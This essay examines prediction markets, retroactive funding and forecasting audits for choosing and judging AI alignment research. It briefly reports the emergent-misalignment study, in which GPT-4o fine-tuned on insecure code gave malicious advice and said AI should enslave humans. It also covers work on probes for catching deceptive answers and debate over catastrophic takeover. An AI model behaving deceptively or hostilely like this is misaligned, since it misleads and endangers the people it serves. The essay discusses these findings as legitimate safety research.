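Thin trading makes prices cheap to manipulate, even if, as Hanson argues, an automated market maker can always provide someone to trade with and two people making a bet have a market of a sort. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, deliberately moved prices on Manifold, a public prediction-market website. In one experiment, they moved each price by four percentage points in markets that used a currency worth about a dollar a unit. The most they spent on any market was $175, far less than a research grant is worth.

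The statistician Roger Peng objected in *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) that most traders would contribute only opinions, since finding out whether a hypothesis is true requires an experiment. This is a good reason not to treat a market price as a scientific result. It is a weaker objection to using prices to choose experiments, because informed opinions are all anyone has before the experiment, and they were useful in Holzmeister and colleagues' test.

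Michael Thicke made a broader case against the idea in a 2017 paper with the same main title, *Prediction Markets for Science*. Thicke agrees that peer review is biased, but argues that markets could make things worse. One of Thicke's worries is that traders need questions with clear answers, and rewording a scientific question to give it a clear answer can change its meaning. The lead's market has this problem because its traders are betting on whether a project will catch 90% of the deceptive answers in one test set, when the lead wants to know whether the project will make AI safer.

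Thicke also warns that the chance of large profits could damage existing scientific institutions and ways of funding research. In *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection*, Hanson replies that Thicke holds markets to an ideal standard instead of comparing them with the institutions we have.

That is a fair reply to the worry about wording, since grant reviewers also rely on imperfect measures. It is less convincing about damage to existing institutions, because a market that made those institutions worse would fail the comparison Hanson asks for. The clearest example of such damage is secrecy, which peer scoring can also encourage. In Hanson's story, the laboratory hides its result until it has placed its bets. He argues that once traders have bet, they have a strong incentive to publicise what they know, because they profit when the price moves. But he concedes that they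 might stay silent if they weren't sure which bets the information favoured.

Another worry is that people who bet against an experiment may want it to fail. Hanson answers in *Academic Stats Prediction Markets* that researchers already referee the work of people they compete with for jobs and grants. They do, but an editor usually knows who the referees are and can ignore a hostile report, while it is harder to notice a technician who has bet against a project and handles the samples carelessly. In his 1990 paper, Hanson acknowledges that someone could harm patients to influence a medical study, and suggests restricting bets only where the danger seems particularly high. He is less worried about insider trading, because "nature has no insiders". But research projects do have insiders, and the outcome of a market on whether the probes will work depends on what a few colleagues do.

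### Paying after the results are in

A funder can avoid choosing between proposals by promising to pay later for whatever turns out to be valuable. Prizes for a specific achievement are an old form of this retroactive funding. In a 1990 paper, Hanson mentions another form, a proposal that governments pay private laboratories each time someone cites one of their papers.

Researchers still need money to start, so they can sell investors a share of the later reward. One way is to issue impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project. The researcher sells some certificates at the start, and if the project goes well, the funder buys them from whoever owns them.

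Suppose a year of work on probes costs $100,000, and an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a funder will consider it valuable four years later. If the investor wants a return of 10% a year, the expected payment has to be at least:

$100,000 × 1.1⁴ ≈ $146,000

The funder would therefore have to promise about $732,000 for success, so long waits are expensive. In return, the funder doesn't have to judge proposals, and investors don't need a written justification from a researcher whose taste they trust. Investors also can't make money by talking down a rival project and getting a refund, as traders in a decision market can.

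But the payment depends on the funder's opinion four years later, so investors may favour projects that will look good to that funder over projects that will do good. They also have to trust the funder to keep its promise. A more serious problem in AI safety is that investors share in a project's success but don't pay for the harm it causes. If a project has a 20% chance of being very useful and an 80% chance of helping somebody build a dangerous system, its certificates are worth as much as those of a project that has the same chance of success but would do no harm if it failed. A funder could refuse in advance to reward projects that were reckless when they began, but somebody would still have to judge the plans.

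## Running a prediction audit in alignment research

Alignment researchers and funders have already tried parts of this scheme, with little money depending on the scores. Some researchers published predictions about experiments before seeing the results, and one large funder has recorded thousands of predictions about its grants. A lead who wants to start small can learn from their experience.

### Predictions about a mouse in a maze

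In early 2023 Alex Turner, whose grant Habryka had recommended, led a team that studied a small neural network that steered a cartoon mouse through mazes. The network's developers had trained it with the cheese always near the top-right corner. Turner's team placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, so at some forks the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

Each member of the team recorded predictions throughout the project, to guard against hindsight. Before publishing any results, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to answer the same questions and promised to share the results even if they were unimpressive. (TurnTrout is Turner's forum name.)

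Readers disagreed widely, for example about whether the network had a single objective, several goals that depended on the situation, or something stranger. One reader gave 80% to a single objective, another gave 60% to several goals, and a third gave 99% to something stranger. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network had several goals.

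The team had reason to favour that answer, because it had built the project around shard theory, which holds that trained agents have several goals and that the situation determines which are active. Some of the questions began with "We will conclude", so the outcome to be predicted was the team's own opinion. One reader refused to put a number on these and wrote "conclude what you want".

Another question was whether the team could steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing at most 0.01% of the network's internal values. Five readers gave probabilities between 1% and 40%. The team found that it could often steer the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 values in a middle layer, or 0.003%. But this worked reliably only for targets towards the upper right, so a judge would have had to decide what "a range" meant.

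Several results surprised the team. They recorded the network's internal values with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from those values while the mouse was moving. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at a fork fell from 81% to 3%. Adding the difference had almost no effect, though it should have made the mouse seek cheese more if it represented a general attraction to cheese, as the team had guessed.

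The team had also expected the mouse to head for either the cheese or the corner, and at first dismissed mazes where it stopped somewhere else as exceptions. One prediction from shard theory was that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for path length. The first analysis supported this, but a more careful one found only weak evidence.

Turner forgot to record a prediction before trying the edit to a single value, which produced one of the project's most striking results. He did record a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. By 2024 he considered this true and called it his most successful prediction. A correct 60% forecast earns an unremarkable Brier score of 0.16. The prediction was impressive because many of his colleagues doubted it, but a score could reflect their doubt only if they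 had recorded forecasts too.

The team's account of its results includes a few of its own predictions but not its answers to the full list, so outsiders can't compare the team with its readers. One reader suggested recording what each prediction assumes, in the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if it doesn't, I expect that". Otherwise a researcher can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the belief behind it.

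### Ten predictions about one paper

In May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) came out 16 days later and reported millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, including some related to deception.

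The table shortens the predictions. Their full text is in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a betting market that someone opened on Manifold afterwards.

| What the paper would include | Casper's probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at examples and judge whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Edits to hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
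| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Evidence that the autoencoder blocks abilities missing from its training data | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in that data, as well as other methods could | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that wasn't in that data | 5% | No |
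| Using the autoencoder to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training the model to withstand interference with its features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits, instead of hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* points for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was his probability that the paper would do it. The total, −0.74, is the number of things the paper did (3) minus the number he expected (3.74), so it measures how far the paper fell short of his expectations, not how well he forecast.

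His Brier score was 0.022, close to a perfect 0, but this is little evidence of skill without other people's forecasts of the same list. He had pointed out in advance that earlier papers had already done the first three things. Someone who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the other seven would have done better, scoring 0.01.

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed. He admired its experiments, but it hadn't shown that sparse autoencoders could beat other methods at any practical task. He was beginning to worry that Anthropic's approach had more to do with "safety washing", or using safety claims to improve a company's image, than with practical safety work.

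His predictions give this conclusion little support. If the last seven items were independent, his own probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of them would happen:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

The chance was probably higher, since a paper without one practical comparison was less likely to include the others. His argument about missing comparisons is stronger, but it doesn't depend on the score.

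Commenters objected that it was valuable to learn whether the method worked on large models at all. Some also thought he was wrong to hold Anthropic partly responsible for a policy memo that treated interpretability as solved. Templeton and colleagues had warned readers not to make too much of the mere existence of features related to deception.

Casper later published eight more predictions about the next such paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that "the next paper" was a fragile way to settle a question because it depended on how a team divided its work into papers. The team might well publish any one of the eight results by itself, but Casper's probabilities implied an average of 1.65 of them in a single paper. The researcher recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date instead. Casper thought 1.65 was reasonable but promised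 not to complain much if the next paper did only one of the eight things and did it really well.

The Manifold market did have a deadline, 26 May 2025. Its 18 traders bet on whether researchers would by then have publicly achieved at least eight of the original ten things, using a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The price was 16% at one point, and the market settled as "no" on 2 June 2025. Since three of the ten had already happened, "no" means only that researchers achieved fewer than five more, which is consistent with either no practical progress that year or a good deal of it. The market's creator presumed that the answer was "no" and gave people a short time to argue otherwise, which is an easy way to settle a question when few people are likely to dispute the answer.

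### Asking researchers before publishing

Researchers can also test their field's judgment by asking colleagues to predict a result before announcing it. Owain Evans and his co-authors did this in 2025 for a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Its answers to unrelated questions then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

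*On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's description of the survey. Researchers who didn't know the results rated how surprising each finding on a long list would be, with the real findings mixed among plausible alternatives. They rated the real ones highly surprising, especially the model's mentions of Hitler and its hostility to humans. After publication, several people said online that the result was obvious, and Evans could point to the survey in response.

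Mixing real and invented results is worth copying, because people then can't guess the answer from being asked. But ratings of surprise aren't probabilities, so nobody can score them, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that this survey was only "a little survey". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* says the responses show "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". They do suggest a gap, but researchers are most likely to run such a survey when a result has already surprised them, so a collection of these surveys would make the field look worse at prediction than it is.

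### What grantmakers have recorded

Funders have much longer records. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. When an investigator recommends a grant, the write-up has an optional section for predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. Some predictions are about the value of the work, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think it is "very good" after two years.

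Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 2,850 of these forecasts. Staff had settled 743 of them as true or false, and 51% of those were true. The Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Calibration was good, with an error of 0.004. The discrimination term was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so the investigators had only a slight ability to tell which events would happen. Most had spent seconds or minutes on each forecast, and Prieto wasn't sure spending longer would be worth the effort.

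The clearest fault was overconfidence in forecasts above 90%, where the predicted events happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such forecasts, but if five came true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Someone whose 95% forecasts came true 95% of the time would get five or fewer right out of eight less than 1% of the time, assuming the eight were independent. The investigators made these forecasts in the same document as their case for the grant, so some may have wanted to sound confident.

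Accuracy didn't decline for longer-range forecasts, probably because people avoided distant questions that looked hard. Investigators also chose their own questions and usually judged the outcomes themselves. Of the 1,345 forecasts that had come due, staff had marked 115 as "not assessed" and had yet to settle 487 (36%). Many of these belonged to grants that might be renewed, so they may well differ from the settled ones.

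GiveWell, which recommends global health grants, had a related problem. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports results for 198 of GiveWell's 660 forecasts. Staff had often been too optimistic about timelines, including their own. For example, they had given a 60% chance that a water-chlorination grant would look cost-effective by April 2023, but by then they hadn't updated the analysis needed to settle the question.

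### A year's audit, worked through

In a hypothetical audit, eight alignment researchers forecast the results of the same 40 experiments over a year, spending five minutes on each forecast. That takes each person 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the group about 27 hours. Writing the questions and judging the results might take another 25 hours, so the whole audit might take about 52 hours, somewhat more than one person's working week.

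Few groups know in January what they will be testing in October, so an administrator who doesn't forecast draws ten experiments each quarter.

| Week of the quarter | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every team lists the experiments it expects to finish by week 11. The administrator draws ten at random and sets a threshold for each where the odds look about even. |
| 2 | A judge from another group reads the questions and rejects any that are too vague to settle. |
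| 3 | The administrator saves the baseline forecasts. Each researcher then spends 50 minutes on the ten questions and sends in sealed answers. |
| 4 to 11 | The teams run the experiments, and the judge settles each question within a week of the result. |
| 12 | The administrator opens the forecasts and gives each researcher their own results. |

The draw has to include dull experiments and ones their owners doubt. If a team drops an experiment, the judge cancels the question and records why. The lead can add a few questions about whether the work will be worthwhile, but should keep them out of the scores, because the safety researchers in TASTE agreed too little for a small panel to settle such questions reliably.

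The baselines should include the base rate from the group's earlier experiments and a forecast from an AI model. Simply asking a model may not produce a useful forecast. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether models could predict which training data would make another model deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. On a set of events of which half had happened, Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 49%, about as accurate as guessing.

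A more structured method did better. An AI model rated how strongly and how broadly the training data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula, fitted to earlier results, then combined these ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared before and how often the target model already showed it. This method scored 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting the base rate of 22%. The outcomes came from multiple-choice tests, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. Still, a group with a few hundred past results could build its own baseline this way.

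Suppose half of the 40 predicted events happen, and one researcher's results look like this:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | 20 | 12 |

Her Brier score is 0.278, worse than if she had always said 50%. Only 12 of the 20 events she forecast at 90% happened. If 90% were the right probability, a result that low would occur less than one time in 2,000, so she is almost certainly overconfident unless many of the experiments failed for the same reason. Treating her 90% forecasts as 60% would improve her score to 0.233, but the lead should test this correction on next year's forecasts.

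The audit can't rank her against her colleagues. Suppose the lead counts how often each person was on the right side of 50%. The 95% margin on one person's accuracy is about:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.155

Someone who was right 65% of the time could therefore have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 50% to 80%. If all eight were equally good, each right 65% of the time with independent mistakes, the top scorer would still beat the bottom scorer by eight or nine questions on average. Shared mistakes would narrow the gap, but if a lead published a league table, the rankings would mostly reflect luck.

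The audit is better at answering questions about the whole group than about individuals. Each researcher owns only about five of the 40 experiments, too few to judge how well any one of them forecasts their own work, but together the owners make 40 such forecasts. If those forecasts average 75% and half of the events happen, the 25-point gap is well outside the margin of error, and the lead has good reason to lower owners' forecasts in future.

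Feedback should be private, like the charts Open Philanthropy gives its investigators. The quarterly meeting should concentrate on the two or three results that surprised nearly everyone, so that people can say which assumption failed. This discussion gives them practice in judgment, as does Olah's exercise of comparing expectations with other people's results, and it is useful even while the scores are too uncertain to compare people.

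### Signs that the audit is failing

The group may start choosing safer projects. The scores won't show this, because the administrator sets each threshold near even odds no matter how safe the experiment is. Once a year the lead could mix this year's experiments with last year's and ask an outsider to rate how much the group could learn from each, without saying which year each came from. If this year's ratings are lower, researchers may be avoiding experiments that could embarrass them.

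Vaguer questions are easier to detect. The judge can count how many questions need rewriting in week 2 and how many later prove impossible to settle. Open Philanthropy's staff marked 13% of the forecasts they reviewed as "not assessed", and a small group with an outside judge should be able to keep that share lower. Phrases such as "we will conclude" and "promising" are early signs that a question is too vague.

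Unsettled entries are a problem even if everyone means to settle them later. The administrator should compare the average forecast on unsettled questions with the average on settled ones. If people were much more confident about the experiments that still have no recorded result, some of those experiments have probably failed without anyone reporting it, and the scores look better than they should.

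The most important results may also come from tests that were never on the list, such as Turner's edit of a single value on a hunch. Researchers can write down a quick probability before an unplanned test, and the administrator can keep these forecasts separate from the random sample. If the year's biggest surprises have no forecasts, the audit measures the group's routine work and misses the choices that depend most on taste.

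The lead should also keep a list of decisions that the forecasts changed, such as an experiment the group dropped or a check it added. If the list is still empty after a year, the group could probably make better use of the 50 hours.

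## Whether a prediction record can replace written reasons

Suppose the researcher with the probes has beaten the base rates, the AI models and their colleagues' average over several years of audits. They ask for another year of funding but would rather not write a theory of impact, because they still can't fully explain why they expect the work to succeed. The lead's answer should depend on what the group would have used the document for.

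### What written reasons are for

| Use of a written justification | How far a track record can do the same |
|---|---|
| Finding the mistake in a plan | Hardly at all. Colleagues learn that a forecast failed, but not which assumption was wrong |
| Building on the plan or coordinating with it | Partly. Another team can plan around a 70% forecast, but doesn't know what news should make it reconsider |
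| Teaching newcomers | Partly. Newcomers learn whose judgment to study, but not how that person thinks |
| Holding the author to a claim | Better than most written cases, because the date, threshold and probability are fixed |

Suppose the researcher gives the project a 30% chance of making AI safer, and a colleague gives it 5%. The lead could use their records to decide whose number to trust, but nobody would learn why the two disagree. If they write out the steps, they might find that both give 90% to the probe working on current models, 70% to a company adopting it and 80% to the company acting on its alarms. They differ only on whether the probe will still work on far more capable models, which the researcher gives 60% and the colleague 10%. Multiplying each person's four probabilities gives about 30% and 5%, so they can focus their discussion on the step where they differ.

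Forecasts without reasons are also easy to combine badly. Suppose one adviser gives the probe a 90% chance of working but only a 10% chance that anybody would use a working probe, and another adviser gives the opposite figures. Each believes there is a 9% chance that the probe will both work and find users. A lead who averages their answers gets 50% for each step and 25% overall, almost three times what either adviser believes. In *making decisions using multiple worldviews*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gives a similar example about applying to university and argues that people often merge beliefs too early, before using them to compare the options. The lead could avoid the error here by asking for the combined probability, but would first have to notice that success depends on both steps.

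### The case for going by results

A written case can be persuasive and still be wrong. If the judge finds that the probe caught 62% of the deceptive answers, nobody can raise that figure to 90% by arguing well.

Debate can also make good judgment look bad. In *leogao's shortform*, leogao points out that rules of thumb which work well in practice can easily look like logical fallacies in an argument, especially against someone who knows the details better. After thousands of similar conversations, one opponent claimed to have a response to basically every argument. This was probably true, leogao thought, but it didn't mean the opponent was right.

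A researcher whose main reason is that the early plots looked clean would lose most arguments with a well-prepared sceptic. But if the researcher has forecast better than the sceptic for years, the lead has good reason to back the researcher anyway, at least on similar questions. In a loosely parallel result, the model that Wen and colleagues trained only on outcomes beat the version they trained to argue first.

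### Whether explanations improve forecasts

If written reasons contain useful information, people who read them should make better forecasts. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI models instead of people. A DeepSeek model explained what a planned change to a small machine-learning program should do. A separate run then forecast the change's effect on performance. It made some forecasts from a description alone, some with the matching explanation added, and some with an explanation from another case.

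The 336 cases consisted of 120 artificial learning problems, 72 cases of predicting how molecules behave in toxicity tests, and 144 cases that used ordinary tables of data. Ning and colleagues could not confirm that the explanations improved accuracy in any of the three groups. The table shows the changes in AUC for the toxicity tests.

| What the forecaster read | Average error | Average gap between two forecasts of the same case |
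|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| Description and matching explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| Description and borrowed explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

The explanations made repeated forecasts agree much more closely without making them more accurate. The explanations contained numerical targets, and a forecaster that reads the same number twice will probably give two similar answers, whether or not the number is right. When Ning and colleagues repeated the test with another DeepSeek model as the forecaster, agreement increased again, but the average error rose from 0.018 to 0.020. Funding panel members who have all read the same justification may agree for the same reason.

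The borrowed explanations did nearly as well partly because they were similar to the matching ones. Each described the same change to a program for the same toxicity test, run with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). In the artificial problems, the borrowed explanation described a different change. On one measure, the error there was 0.19 with the matching explanation and 0.24 with the borrowed one. But it was 0.23 with no explanation, so the borrowed explanation may have done some harm.

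The test on ordinary tables was weaker because the software that sorted each explanation into standard fields returned nothing usable in 78 of the 144 cases. In a later run, the forecaster received the full text every time, and there was still no detectable gain.

The forecaster could use a good reason when given one. Ning and colleagues built 40 more tasks and wrote notes on whether the hidden pattern in the data was a straight line or a curve. The pattern's shape largely determined whether the planned change would help. A true note cut the forecaster's average error from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8, while a false note raised it to 8.2.

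This suggests that reasons improve forecasts when they tell readers something they don't already know. The AI-written explanations probably added little, since the model that wrote them had much the same information as the forecaster. A person who has worked on probes for three years knows things their colleagues don't, so their reasons could be more useful. They could also mislead, as the false notes did, and nobody had guaranteed that they were true. Small changes to small programs are also very different from a year-long project with many steps. Ning and colleagues measured only whether explanations improved a forecast, so their results don't show whether written reasons help colleagues find mistakes or coordinate their work.

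A group could run the same test on itself during an audit. Each forecaster would read the owner's reasons for a random half of the experiments and only a description of the rest. If the forecasts made with reasons were no better than the others after a few years, the lead could stop asking for reasons as an aid to prediction, but might still want them for other purposes.

### When rival theories predict the same results

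A good prediction record is least helpful for judging whether a method will still work on AI systems far more capable than today's, which is the most important question in alignment.

Alex Turner argued about this with several critics in a forum exchange after the maze project. One critic expected AI to look great until it went catastrophically wrong, so good behaviour from current systems didn't count against the worry. Turner objected that a theory compatible with anything before the catastrophe should lose credibility relative to theories that make sharper predictions. The critic replied that the two theories would probably make the same short-term predictions, so neither would become more credible. The critic thought evidence favouring one over the other would come later, when everybody might already be dead, but would count being alive in 20 or 30 years as evidence for Turner's view.

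Turner denied that the predictions were the same. He argued that if human goals were as hard to specify as many people had claimed, making GPT-4 helpful should have been very hard. And if an AI's intelligence and goals could not be separated, researchers shouldn't have been able to reduce flattery with little apparent loss of ability by subtracting a pattern from a model's internal numerical values. Turner said that he had predicted these results in conversation and that the critic had expected the opposite.

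Others answered that the worry was about a different kind of system. One compared Turner's argument to judging a theory of Go by chess moves. Another expected trouble only from opaque systems that act much more independently and understand their own situation well, and thought such systems would be too clever to fail in obvious ways.

A small calculation shows how far near-term results could settle such a dispute. Suppose the lead considers three theories about probes, then sees ten independent results that all match the optimistic theory's predictions.

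| Theory | Probability it gave each result | Far more capable systems | Lead's belief before | Lead's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | Probes keep working | 50% | 82.4% |
| Pessimistic | 60% | Probes fail | 40% | 1.1% |
| Mixed | 90% | Probes fail | 10% | 16.5% |

Each result favours the theories under which it had a 90% probability by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and ten results favour them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The lead's probability that probes will fail on far more capable systems falls from 50% to 17.6%, so Turner is right that near-term results can count for a lot. But the mixed theory predicts those results as well as the optimistic one does, so no number of further successes can bring the probability of failure below 10 / 60, or 16.7%. To lower it further, the lead needs either an argument that the mixed theory should have started below 10%, or a test on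 more capable systems.

A commenter on Ngo's post describes the same situation, in which two models of the world each make many correct predictions, mostly about different things, and contradict each other only about alignment. The commenter thinks people should then admit that one model must be wrong and that they don't know which. To find out, they have to look at why each model works where it does and whether that reason applies to alignment, which a forecasting score doesn't show.

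Much of the exchange was also about predictions that nobody seems to have written down, so outsiders can't check them. Turner judged rival theories by what they should have implied about GPT-4, while one critic was confident that in 2019 they could have predicted its behaviour from a description of its training.

Even a recorded prediction may be irrelevant to the dispute. In another discussion, an alignment researcher had wrongly expected larger models to do worse on data unlike their training data, and considered the result informative. A colleague replied that neither outcome would have been clearly relevant to alignment. Before scoring a disagreement like this, the lead should ask both sides which results would change their minds. If they can't name any, their forecasts will measure how well they predict experiments but won't help the lead choose between their theories.

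### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop and spread the worry that advanced AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he considered that outcome almost certain. That May, Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky implied he had an excellent forecasting record when he had no record that anyone could score.

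Commenters discussed a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether a small group could build an AI that rapidly improved itself and took over the world. Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing, but the reverse had happened with language models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect general methods to win, but he thought the claim about small groups looked bad because AI development now cost billions of dollars.

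Davis warned that this exercise didn't produce a track record, because almost anyone can argue afterwards that events surprised their own side less. Christiano wanted people to make actual predictions. One disagreement later became easier to judge. Habryka had expected teams of about ten people to keep pushing AI forward, and ten months later Davis noted that OpenAI listed almost 300 contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but added that he had also expected huge teams to contribute. If he had forecast the probability that a team of fewer than 20 would build the leading model by a certain date, they could have scored it.

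In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked. After a long discussion, he wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference more explicitly or dropped it.

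Ngo replied to Garfinkel that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since most people without embarrassing predictions have made no big claims. He also warned that judging people by their stated beliefs favours those who repeat what others think, so everyone ends up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Garfinkel answered that being original and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

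They also disagreed about how much exact probabilities matter. Ngo thought people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his ideas a lot of weight, since few decisions depend on whether he is 45% or 90% sure of a claim. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a counterexample in the replies to Garfinkel. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it matters in half of them, so the work is 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had only heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was 99.99%, and another commenter guessed it was really about 95%, but even then the work would be ten times as valuable at 50%.

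Another reply defended written reasons on the grounds that simple experiments cannot test all the key claims about far more capable AI today. Anyone who ignored the quality of a person's arguments would therefore discard most of the evidence about how far to trust that person.

That seems right for the distant claims, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's concern about probabilities. A research lead could reasonably ask an original but overconfident colleague which problems deserve attention, then rely on someone else's estimate of whether a particular project will work. Ngo's defence also doesn't excuse every miss, because a person who makes bold claims can still give them modest probabilities.

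### Asking for fewer reasons

One compromise between requiring a full justification for everything and requiring none is to give researchers with good records a small budget they can spend without explaining why. Ngo suggests something similar for people torn between worldviews, who would give each worldview a share of the resources instead of averaging their beliefs. In a group of five with $1 million a year, each researcher might get $20,000 to spend freely, and a strong record might double that. The bonus should stay small because luck strongly affects scores based on only a few dozen forecasts. The lead should still ask for reasons before any work that could help somebody build a dangerous system, since an accurate forecaster can be careless about harm.

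Another option is to require reasons only above a certain cost. Suppose writing and reviewing a justification takes three and a half working days, at $1,000 a day, and has a 10% chance of stopping a project that would have been a waste. The review pays for itself if the project costs more than:

$3,500 / 0.1 = $35,000

A $100,000 year of work on probes is well above that threshold, and a $5,000 two-week pilot is far below it. Reviewers sometimes stop good projects too, so the true threshold is probably higher.

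The lead can also ask researchers to turn their reasons into predictions. Ning and colleagues used a card with six fields for this. The researcher with the probes might fill it in as follows.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction | The probe will catch more deception than a monitor that reads the answers |
| Size | It will catch 5 to 15 percentage points more |
| Something to measure along the way | The same internal pattern will mark deceptive answers in both models |
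| Where the benefit should appear | On questions where the model knows that its answer is false |
| What would count against the idea | A classifier that sees only the length of each answer does just as well |
| What a different experiment would show | The advantage will disappear if the model is honestly mistaken |

If the probe fails, colleagues can use the card to see which part of the reasoning went wrong, which they couldn't do with a single forecast of success. The researcher also has to explain less than in an essay, since they can expect the same internal pattern in both models without being able to say why.

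People have to ask for this detail. On the artificial problems, AI models filled in all six fields in 59 of 60 cases when Ning and colleagues gave them the card, but covered all six in none of 60 ordinary proposals. The card didn't improve the models' judgment. They got the direction right 58% of the time with the card and 60% without it, and always predicting an improvement would have done about as well. Their ranges contained the result 56% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

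The researcher and the sceptical colleague disagreed about whether probes will still work on far more capable models, and none of the six fields covers that question. However good the researcher's record is, the lead should ask for a written paragraph on it. The researcher should explain why more capable models would still represent deception in a form that a probe can read, and name a discovery that would make them give up that belief, such as a training method that teaches models to hide deception from probes.
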